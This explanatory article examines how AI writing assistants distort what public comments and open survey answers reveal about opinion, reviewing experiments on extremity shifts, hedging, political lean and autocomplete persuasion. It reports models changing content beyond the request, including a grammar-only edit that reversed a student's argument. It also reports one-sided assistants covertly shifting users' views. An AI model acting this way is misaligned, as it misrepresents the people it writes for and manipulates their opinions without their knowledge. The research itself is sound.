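# AI-Assisted Political Writing and the Measurement of Public Opinion

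## What is measured when people write their opinions with AI help?

Governments, pollsters and legislators learn what the public thinks partly by counting answers to fixed questions and partly by reading what people write, such as replies to open-ended survey questions, comments on proposed regulations and letters to representatives. Many people now write these texts with help from assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models. The assistant may finish a sentence, tidy the grammar or write the whole text from a few notes. Survey researchers have long studied people who relay someone else's answers, such as an interviewer who writes down a spoken reply or a relative who answers for someone too ill to talk. AI assistance raises the same question of how closely the recorded answer matches the person's own view.

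In a hypothetical example, a city proposes a congestion charge, and a resident rates her support at 60 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), meaning she is mildly in favour with reservations. She gives an AI assistant that number, asks it to write a comment, likes the draft and submits it. People who see only her comment estimate her support at 70. The city then publishes the average support across all the comments.

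*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,501 British adults. The writers rated political propositions, listed their reasons, wrote a paragraph and then edited a second paragraph drafted by an AI model. Other people judged both paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the edited AI drafts made writers look 4.5 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. The ten-point gap in the congestion example is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

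The woman's 60 is her *held opinion*, the position she reports directly before any AI help. The 70 is her *expressed position*, the one that readers or coders find in her text. The city computes its published total from expressed positions alone and never sees the 60. *Drift* is the distance between the expressed position with AI help and a benchmark, which is either the held opinion or a text that the same person wrote unaided. If readers would have put her unaided comment at 64, the drift is ten points from her held opinion and six points from her unaided comment.

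### Kinds of AI help

Researchers who study AI help with writing use the term *AI-mediated communication*. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person, and the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed. An AI writing assistant is one kind of *mediator*, which is any person or tool between a respondent and the recorded answer.

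Four kinds of help matter most for political writing. Autocomplete works within the sentence being written. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that offered a suggestion after the writer had paused for about two seconds, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. With drafting, the writer supplies a rating or notes and gets back a full paragraph. With rewriting, the writer submits a finished text and asks for a better one. Grammar correction is supposed to fix errors without changing the content.

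Hancock and colleagues classify systems by, among other things, magnitude (how much the AI changes the message) and autonomy (how far it works without the sender's supervision). Drafting from a bare number should rank high on magnitude and grammar correction low. But a writer's request is a poor guide to what the AI returns. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays on self-driving cars, with one instruction being to fix only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of a gradual transition did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. The corrected version reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

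### Four ways a total can go wrong

Suppose the city publishes an average of 70, but the residents' average was 60 before anyone wrote anything. At least four different sequences of events would produce the published figure.

In the simplest case, every resident's opinion is at 60, everyone writes in with an assistant's help, and readers place every text at 70, 10 points away from the writer's opinion.

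The assistant's suggestions may instead persuade the residents, moving their opinions from 60 to 70 as they write. Each text then matches its writer's opinion, and a researcher who collected ratings only after the writing would find no drift. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which opinionated language models shifted both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. Whether the total is wrong in this case depends on whether the city wanted the opinions people held before writing or those they held afterwards.

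A third possibility is that half the residents are at 50 and half are at 70. AI help cuts the time needed to write a comment from an evening to five minutes, but only the keener half, those at 70, write one. The comments average 70, although none of them misrepresents its author. This is a *composition effect*, a change in the overall result that occurs because different people respond, or because some people respond more often.

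Finally, the genuine comments may average 60, but if somebody adds one fabricated comment at 100 for every three genuine ones, the overall average rises to 70 ((3 × 60 + 100) / 4). A *fabricated response* is one that somebody submits without the knowledge of the person named, or that has no person behind it. Fabricating responses doesn't require a modern language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission took comments on net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to StatsChat's *Public comments, petitions, and other self-selected samples* (2017), the Wall Street Journal contacted a random sample of nearly 3,000 commenters, and most of those it reached had not submitted the comment attached to their details.

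All of these histories produce the same number on the city's website, but each needs a different check. The city could detect drift in the texts with ratings taken before the writing, but it would need ratings from both before and after to detect a change of opinion. It would need to know something about the residents who stayed silent to detect a composition effect, and it would have to contact the person named to detect a forgery. Several of these errors can also occur at once, and they may partly offset each other.

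Survey statisticians use a general scheme, total survey error, to classify such problems. *The total survey error framework* in Bit by Bit divides errors into those of measurement (what the researcher learns from the people who answer) and those of representation (who answers). Drift is a measurement error and so, roughly, is a change of opinion during the writing. Composition effects are errors of representation. Fabrication fits neither category well, since there is no respondent to measure.

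### Random and systematic error

Errors in judging individual responses distort an average more when they tend to be in the same direction. Suppose readers typically misjudge a comment by 20 points, but are too high as often as too low. They then learn little about a writer from a single comment, but the average of 100 comments will typically be off by about 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.2. This is because, when errors are random and independent, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of comments.

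If an AI assistant adds ten points to every text's score, the average will be about ten points too high whether there are 100 comments or 10,000. The larger sample is arguably worse, because its narrow margin of error makes a wrong figure look precise.

*Bit by Bit* formally defines bias and variance by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the mean of the results and the truth, and variance is the spread of the results around their mean. Expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. An estimate with a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 1 therefore has a typical error of about 2.2 points, and it is more accurate on average than an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 5. Some bias may therefore be tolerable, but collecting more responses will not remove it.

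Random errors cancel out when they are independent, but thousands of writers who use the same model may share its habits. A systematic drift can also leave the average unchanged. If the assistant pushes everyone away from the midpoint, the woman at 60 moves to 70 and a neighbour at 40 moves to 30, but the two still average 50. The city then looks more divided than it is, and a pollster would overstate the share of people with strong views while still reporting the correct mean.

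A survey can in principle estimate each component of its error separately. Groves and Lyberg (2010) observed in *Total survey error* that most surveys do not, because the designs that would allow it are burdensome.

### What each kind of response is used to infer

Pollsters use questions with fixed answers to estimate how opinion is divided in a population. They choose whom to ask and offer everyone the same options, so respondents don't write anything that an AI assistant could phrase for them.

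Researchers use open-ended questions mainly to find the reasons behind an answer. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, used a telephone survey in which interviewers asked people what came to mind as they considered questions such as whether the government should cut services. Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured and sorted it into one of more than 140 categories. When two coders handled the same interview, they differed in roughly 10 to 15 percent of cases. Interpreting people's positions therefore involves some error even when they had no help expressing them.

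Public comments have a less settled purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells commenters in a tip sheet on its website that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often counts for more than a thousand form letters. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives similar guidance, though it allows that public support or opposition may help guide policy. In its announcement of a panel on the subject, the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, described a "major disconnect" between citizens who treat commenting as voting and regulators who want technical information. Comments can also inform elected officials who may have no other systematic access to public views on an issue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021). Legislators' staff can likewise read a letter for its argument or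 for the constituent's circumstances, or add it to a tally of how the district feels.

Drift causes the most harm when an agency counts comments for and against, or grades their intensity, because the agency is then treating the comments as a poll. When an agency reads a comment for a technical fact, it can check the fact regardless of who phrased it.

Public comments are a poor measure of public opinion even without AI, because commenters are volunteers, not a random sample. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2018), Einstein, Palmer and Glick coded thousands of instances of citizens speaking about housing at planning and zoning meetings and matched the speakers to a voter file. The speakers were demographically unrepresentative of their communities and overwhelmingly opposed to new housing. Speaking at a meeting takes more effort than sending a comment, so the skew in written comments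 may differ. Still, comparing AI-assisted comments with public opinion would attribute to the assistant a gap that partly existed without it. The fair comparison is with what the same people would have written, or what the same docket would have contained, without AI.

### Is there a true opinion to depart from?

The woman's 60 is less stable than we have assumed so far. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports a survey that put the same questions to the same Americans in January and June 1980. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Answers also depend on the wording and order of questions. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of respondents would admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73 percent among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed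 into Russia.

Political scientists disagree about what underlies survey answers. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real attitude on many issues and pick an answer almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that attitudes are stable and that vague questions make the answers vary. Zaller and Feldman reject both accounts. They think most people have reasons on both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons come to mind most readily at that moment. Their 1987 data support this view. Across two interviews about a month apart, around two-thirds of respondents volunteered at least one reason for each side.

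These accounts imply different things about drift. If Achen is right, the 60 is a noisy measurement of a fixed attitude, and a text that reads as 70 is a less accurate one. If Converse is right, many writers have no position for a text to depart from. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the rating and the comment are two samples from the same mixed set of reasons, and an assistant can change which reasons come to mind. That fits what Bhat and colleagues found in 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began to judge the AI's suggestions before they had finished thinking for themselves, then built on the ideas in them. The assistant in that study was deliberately one-sided, which probably made the pattern easier to see.

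*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) argues that respondents also use their answers to cheer for a party, to provoke researchers they think are biased, or to show what sort of citizen they are. For example, someone who falsely claims to have voted may be expressing a civic identity more than reporting a memory.

The held opinion can still serve as a benchmark, but these problems limit what researchers can claim from it. Panel studies with three or more interviews suggest that nearly all the instability in people's answers is random, so it largely cancels out in a group average even though it makes any one person's rating unreliable. Question-order effects do not cancel out, so a researcher has to keep the questionnaire the same across the groups they compare.

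Unaided text is not inherently a more accurate measure of a person's opinion than assisted text. A man who rates the congestion charge at 90 but writes with difficulty might produce two flat sentences that readers place at 65. With an assistant's help, he might write a paragraph that they place at 85. That is 20 points away from his unaided text, but the help has reduced the error in measuring his actual opinion from 25 points to 5.

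Many writers believe that AI help expresses their opinions better than they could alone. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. In 52.1 percent of those, or about a third of all cases, they said it better reflected their opinion. These reports are not conclusive, since the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt fully in control and did not notice the AI's influence. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate overall. But every writer in that study could produce a paragraph of at least 100 words unaided, so the result is weak evidence about people who find that hard and have the most to gain from AI help.

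## How far does AI-assisted text depart from the writer's opinion?

Two experiments published in 2026 compared writing done with and without AI help. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made British writers look more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues found that Americans who relied heavily on an assistant more often wrote an essay that took no side. These main findings conflict less than they seem to, because the British study always gave the model the writer's opinion, while the Americans could ask for an essay without having an opinion.

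### Drafts from a known opinion

Röttger and colleagues ran their main experiment in June and July 2025. Their 1,501 writers were representative of the UK census on age, gender and race. Each writer received three propositions drawn at random from a list of 100. The list covered topics from healthcare to immigration and included as many left-wing as right-wing positions. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory for everyone eligible. Writers gave a 0–100 rating, at least two reasons as bullet points and a paragraph for each proposition.

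One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used at the time) then wrote a competing paragraph. The model received only one of the writer's three answers: the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. If it received the paragraph, it was told either to "rewrite" or to "improve" it at the same length. Every writer worked with all three models and all three kinds of input. Writers had to edit the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and then say which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

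Writers edited 23 percent of the AI drafts, and the typical edit changed only a few percent of the text. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases and their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort probably wasn't the reason for the preference.

The low edit rate is harder to interpret. A paid participant loses nothing if a stranger misjudges their view of vaccine mandates. Someone objecting to a road past their own house might read the draft more carefully, and Röttger and colleagues accept that higher stakes could lead to more editing. In a follow-up study, however, they found that a pop-up warning about AI's distortions did not make writers edit more.

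A separate group of 10,017 British adults then judged the paragraphs blind on 29 attributes, with about ten readers per paragraph. The main analysis excludes the 16 percent of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would be unlikely to send the AI version. Including these cases did not change the conclusions.

Besides the 4.5-point rise in extremity, readers of the AI-assisted paragraphs found the writers 7.8 points more confident. The rise in extremity is an *extremity shift*, a move away from the midpoint of the scale in the direction the writer already leans. The paper's first version, *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, reported shifts of 4.3 points in extremity and 7.4 in confidence, differences too small to matter here.

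The size of that shift depends on how the researchers scaled extremity. Their formula for a follow-up study defines it as the distance between the writer's perceived stance and 50. On that definition, a supporter whom readers would have placed at 70 moves to 74.5, and an opponent at 30 moves to 25.5. But a distance from 50 can only run from 0 to 50, and the main text describes the result as points on a 0–100 scale. If the researchers doubled the distances to fill that scale, the supporter would move only to about 72. Anyone who uses the 4.5-point figure to estimate the error in a published total should calculate the error both ways.

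The 4.5-point shift is measured from the writer's unaided paragraph, not from the opinion the writer holds. Part of the shift may occur because readers are surer which side the writer is on. Someone who can't tell which side a muddled paragraph takes may rate it close to 50, and would then rate a clearer paragraph with the same message further from 50. Readers did find the AI paragraphs clearer, by 9 points in the first version's figures, and paragraphs that seemed clearer also tended to seem more extreme (a correlation of 0.52). To the extent that clarity explains the shift, it could bring readers closer to the writer's actual view. The comparison with writers' self-reports suggests otherwise, since AI help made readers less accurate overall. But the main text gives no figures for this result, so it doesn't establish how far the shift takes a writer from their own 0–100 rating.

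In the first version's figures, readers saw 8.9 points more hope and 9.5 points more optimism in the AI-assisted paragraphs, but 3.2 points less anger and 3.1 points less disgust. The same letter can look both more extreme and less angry. An official would therefore underestimate opposition to a policy if they judged it by how angry people sound, and overestimate it if they looked for firm, unqualified statements.

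AI help also made writers seem more alike in how confident they were. Readers' ratings of confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for the human paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. The narrower spread makes it harder for someone reading many comments to tell firm supporters from hesitant ones.

Although writers did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, they mostly accepted its drafts. When asked how happy they were for AI to do this, they answered 35 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

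### Notes compared with a finished paragraph

The less text a writer supplied, the more the result differed from what the writer would have produced alone. Röttger and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts over the 20 attributes that readers scored from 0 to 100. Paragraphs written from a rating shifted by an average of 10.2 points, and those written from bullet points by 9.8. When the model was given the writer's full paragraph, the average shift was 5.9 points when it was asked to improve the text and 4.5 when it was asked to rewrite it.

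These averages cover much more than political opinion, including how informative the paragraph seemed, which rose by 22.7 points overall. Extremity shifted most when the model worked from bullet points. In a follow-up study that used only bullet points, the researchers measured an extremity shift of 7.4 points when they did not try to reduce it.

Lists of reasons produced more extreme text than bare ratings, possibly because the lists gave the model no sign of the writer's doubts. A rating of 60 indicates lukewarm support, whereas a model given only two reasons in favour may present both as strong arguments. If so, writers could reduce the drift by supplying a rating along with their notes, but no model in the experiment received both.

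The choice of model made little difference. The average shift across the same 20 attributes was 8.4 points for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. No two models produced statistically significant shifts in opposite directions on any attribute.

### The essay on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model write less than 40 percent of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 were heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral.

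The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40 percent of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 68 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 4 percent of the time. But there were only 27 heavy users, so each essay accounts for nearly four percentage points of their neutral share.

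Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey what the users really thought, but their study design can't establish this. The questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money, so the study has no record of users' prior opinions to compare with the essays. Heavy users also didn't write a second essay without help. The 68.9 percent figure is a difference between two groups of people, and some or all of it may be drift.

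Participants also chose how much to use the chat window, although the researchers had randomly assigned who got it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the AI write the essay, and they might have written something neutral without it.

In the published transcripts, it is hard to separate the user's contribution from the model's. One heavy user explicitly asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. The user had already asked the model for essay ideas, and one of the ten it gave was that money matters less to happiness once basic needs are met. The user may have believed this already or may have picked it up from the list, as writers often did with the suggestions in the study by Bhat and colleagues. Another heavy user asked the model the essay question directly,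 received a two-sided answer, and then asked for an "objective" opening, a "subjective" passage and a synthesis.

Comparing all 55 people who had the chat window with all 45 who did not would avoid the problem of self-selection. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the people working alone, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about a third, since heavy users were roughly half of that group. In a sample of 100, an increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

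Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, though both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. In the British study, by contrast, many writers chose the AI paragraph because it better reflected their opinion. But the questions were different, and a person can think that a text states their opinion well and still feel that it doesn't sound like them.

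### Editing a finished essay

In another test, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by using 86 existing essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to revise the same first drafts, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

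The researchers measured the changes with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, to a region that contained none of the human essays.

The amount of change depended heavily on the instruction. Abdulhai and colleagues describe one of their five instructions as asking for minimal edits, but the prompt in their appendix told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so large changes are unsurprising. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", had much smaller effects. On one embedding measure, without the expert's comments, GPT-5-mini moved essays by 0.051 under the grammar prompt and by 0.240 under the prompt described as minimal.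 Gemini moved them by 0.039 and 0.347.

The expert's comments explain some of the change even in the grammar condition. They included advice on claims, evidence and reasoning, which could lead a model to change the content when it was asked to fix the grammar. On a second embedding measure, adding the comments roughly tripled the effect of grammar edits, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The grammar edit that reversed a student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks also added a remark about production costs.

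Grammar correction looks like the least distorting help that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. It could still mislead anyone counting opinions, because reversing a single comparison can make an opponent look like a supporter. The average distance between embeddings is a poor measure of how often that happens.

More general revisions changed the kind of argument as well as the wording. They cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which removed much of the first-person experience from the essays. That could be a bigger loss than a few points of drift for a legislator who reads letters to learn about constituents' circumstances.

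Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the shared direction of the edits as a move towards supporting self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many essays changed sides, and movement in an embedding isn't the same as movement from opposition to support. One of their examples looks much like the extremity shift in the British study. A student gave arguments on both sides and concluded that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. GPT-5-mini dropped most of the objections and called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course".

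### Why one study found extremity and the other neutrality

The most important difference is probably what information the model had about the writer's opinion. In the British experiment, it always received a rating, a set of reasons or a paragraph, and was asked to express that person's view. In the money study, participants could ask for an essay without taking a position, and covering both sides is a reasonable response to a prompt that contains only a question.

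In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) found that a single model could produce neutral or one-sided text about climate change, depending on the user's request. The model was GPT 5.4 mini, released in March 2026, which OpenAI then used as a fallback for people on the free version of ChatGPT. Other AI models scored its answers from −2 (entirely on one side) to +2 (entirely on the other). The average score was −0.06, almost exactly neutral, when realistic requests took no side, and −1.98 when they favoured urgent climate action.

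The topics differed too. "Does money lead to happiness?" is easy to answer with "it depends", and several of the AI-written essays cited research showing that it does depend. A proposition that the government should mandate a vaccine pushes people towards yes or no. Length may also have mattered, because the British paragraphs were about 100 to 150 words, while the sample essays on money ran to several hundred, which left more room for opposing arguments.

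The model in the money study, GPT-4o-mini, also tended to hedge. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested it on 212 issues in *IssueBench*. When told to write about an issue in positive terms, it consistently did so, but on 77 of the issues it also mentioned drawbacks. *IssueBench* contains no human texts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model hedges more or less than people writing unaided.

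The way each study measured the writer's position could also have contributed to the difference. Human readers in the British study scored it on a continuous scale, so their scores could reflect a change from 70 to 75. GPT-4o sorted the American essays into yes, no and neutral, categories that would show a shift from mild agreement to "it depends" but not one from mild to strong agreement.

The British result deserves more weight as a guide to comments on a specific proposal. It rests on 1,501 people and 100 propositions, compares two texts from the same person, and uses human judges who didn't know that AI was involved. The finding on neutrality comes from 27 self-selected users and one barely political question. It is plausible for people who turn to an assistant before they have made up their minds, but the evidence is much weaker. If a consultation attracts both kinds of writer, AI help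 might make committed supporters and opponents sound firmer while adding noncommittal comments from everyone else.

### Do assistants favour one political side?

An extremity shift affects supporters and opponents alike. A *directional shift* moves the text of everyone who uses an assistant towards the same side of an issue, so it changes the average. The British study's measure of extremity cannot detect a directional shift because it does not account for which side the writer is on.

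Most recent audits place AI models left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, including Claude at 25, Gemini at 28 and GPT at 29. xAI's Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites similar findings for most leading models, but says some evaluations place Grok on the left and others on the right. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes research in which people perceived a leftward slant in various models' answers about US politics but preferred more neutral answers.

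A model that shows a political lean on a test may not show it in a letter that someone asks it to write. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that audits usually rely on abstract tests designed for people, not on the practical tasks people use models for. A resident who wants a letter against a congestion charge has already supplied the position, whereas a model answering a political questionnaire has to give its own.

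*IssueBench* distinguishes two kinds of stance. A model has a *default stance* if it tends to take a side when the request names an issue but no position. It has a *distorted stance* if it consistently fails to express the position the user requested. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues combined 3,916 templates, based on real requests for writing help, with 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative versions. They tested eight models current in November 2024, so their figures describe an older generation of models.

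GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 111 of the 212 issues, meaning that it mostly took the same side when the issue was worded neutrally. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but others are politically contested, including support for gender-inclusive language and for cutting carbon emissions. The researchers had data on US voters' opinions for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. The voter data came from volunteers on a website, not a random sample, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics.

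Outright distortion was rare. There was only one issue on which GPT-4o-mini mostly argued against the position it had been told to take. It wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when told to be positive, and consistently negative texts on 197 when told to be negative. But the more favourably it wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly negative text when told to.

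Chalkidis's results suggest that the wording of the templates exaggerated some of the default stances. A template needs a phrase for the issue that fits into many sentences, and that phrase can suggest an answer. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response", for example, seems to imply that a response is needed. GPT 5.4 mini's texts on climate change scored −1.56 with supposedly neutral templates and −0.06 with more natural requests, which another AI model wrote from real examples. Human judges found these requests about as realistic as genuine ones and more realistic than the templates.

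The template results are still relevant to public comments, because many people may paste a consultation's official title into their request. If the title presupposes that a problem is serious, it could influence the assistant's text in the same way.

When a request did take a side, GPT 5.4 mini's text took the same side, but how far it went depended on which side that was. The table shows Chalkidis's results for natural requests for writing help on five of the six topics. Each figure is the distance from neutral towards the side in brackets, where 1 means substantially on that side and 2 means entirely on it.

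| Topic | No side requested | One side requested | Other side requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 0.06 (urgent action) | 1.98 (urgent action) | 1.00 (moderate) |
| Immigration | 0.00 | 1.82 (more open) | 0.85 (more restrictive) |
| Adoption of AI | close to 0 | 1.38 (favourable) | 1.74 (sceptical) |
| Israel–Palestine | 0.00 | 1.02 (pro-Israel) | 1.67 (pro-Palestinian) |
| US/Israel–Iran conflict | 0.00 | 1.10 (pro-US/Israel) | 1.38 (pro-Iran) |

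These differences can shift the average opinion expressed in one direction even if every user states a position and the model never argues for the opposite side. Suppose half the commenters on immigration ask for a text favouring a more open policy and half ask for one favouring a more restrictive policy. If the texts score as they do in the table, they will average about 0.49 towards openness. The same calculation gives 0.49 towards urgent action on climate change and about 0.3 towards the Palestinian side. On AI, it gives about 0.2 towards scepticism, which is not clearly a left-wing or right-wing position.

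These figures may overstate the problem. Chalkidis instructed the AI model that wrote the requests to make the two sides equally forceful, but that is difficult when the positions differ. The alternative to urgent climate action was a moderate position, and a faithful text supporting it should probably contain some concessions. A score of 1.00 might be what that user wanted. The study did not measure real writers' opinions, so it can show that the model responded unequally to two sets of requests, but not how far either set of texts drifted from a person's view. A test of that would combine Chalkidis's separate treatment of each side with the ratings and human readers of the British study.

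An assistant can also influence a text without being asked to write it. When users who favoured more open immigration asked GPT 5.4 mini for information, its answers leaned towards their view by 0.78 points on average. Users who favoured restrictions got answers that were almost neutral. If both groups then wrote their own comments from what they had read, those who favoured more open immigration would have more material to support their view.

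There is little sign that different assistants lean in different directions, which would make directional shifts matter less because their errors could partly cancel out. The eight models in *IssueBench* took very similar stances on nearly every issue. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen differed from the others. Chalkidis reports that even Grok 4.3, the most obvious candidate to lean the other way, showed a pattern similar to that of GPT 5.4 mini.

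## Does writing with AI change what the writer thinks?

In experiments with deliberately one-sided autocomplete, when the AI moved a text away from its writer's opinion, the opinion sometimes shifted too, usually without the writer noticing. There is much less evidence on how much an ordinary assistant changes opinions, or how long the changes last.

### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. About a third of the participants wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. The researchers gave the tool hidden instructions to suggest text either for or against social media. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half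 after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word.

The researchers then had 500 other people judge the texts sentence by sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad for society in 38 percent of their sentences and that it is good in 28 percent. Compared with this group, writers with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28 percent to about 44 percent, rather than to the 57 percent that multiplying by 2.04 would give. The smaller rise also fits the paper's other averages better.

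After the task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Thirty-five percent of those who had written alone said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary between people, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction.

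The texts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as far as the attitudes. The comparison is rough because a single survey answer and a set of judged sentences contain different amounts of error. Still, it suggests a change of mind accounts for only part of the change in the text.

Convenience probably explains some of the remaining effect. The assistants affected the texts of people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as those of people who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers' texts also shifted, and few participants let the tool write for them. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model.

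### More contested issues

People's minds are fairly easy to change about social media, and Jakesch and colleagues chose the subject partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then tested more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

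In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others were shown suggested phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without the tool. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, which made the study's purpose harder to guess.

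People who used the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone, according to press reports. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Half a point on that scale equals 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Autocomplete also moved opinions more than the fixed list did, so the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people skim a list but have to deal with a suggestion that appears in the middle of their own sentence.

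Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted no suggested text. This is weaker evidence than the overall result because these users chose to reject the suggestions, but that choice probably makes the shift more surprising. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that rejected all of them should contain more opponents of testing than the control group.

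The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure change in the same people. Those who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not move.

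### Warnings

Few people in these experiments recognised that the assistant was one-sided. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. In the later experiments, about three-quarters of the assistant's users called it "reasonable and balanced".

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce its effect. They warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in participants' views.

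Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot set up to change their minds. Some first read a notice that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by about half. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

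The wording of the warnings may explain part of the contrast. Naaman describes telling people outright that the AI was biased, but Science News likens the warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If Science News is right, the warning was much weaker than Orchinik and Rand's notice. The setting may also matter. In a conversation, a forewarned person can treat the chatbot as an opponent and discount its arguments. Someone writing an essay soon has the same argument in their own words and may stop thinking of it as the AI's. Nobody has yet compared the two settings using the same warning and topic, so this explanation is a guess.

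### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues give the best account of what happens while people write with AI. Participants wrote about social media with a similar tool, then watched a replay of the session and described what they had been thinking. The researchers call the writing process that participants described *reactive writing* and divide it into three steps.

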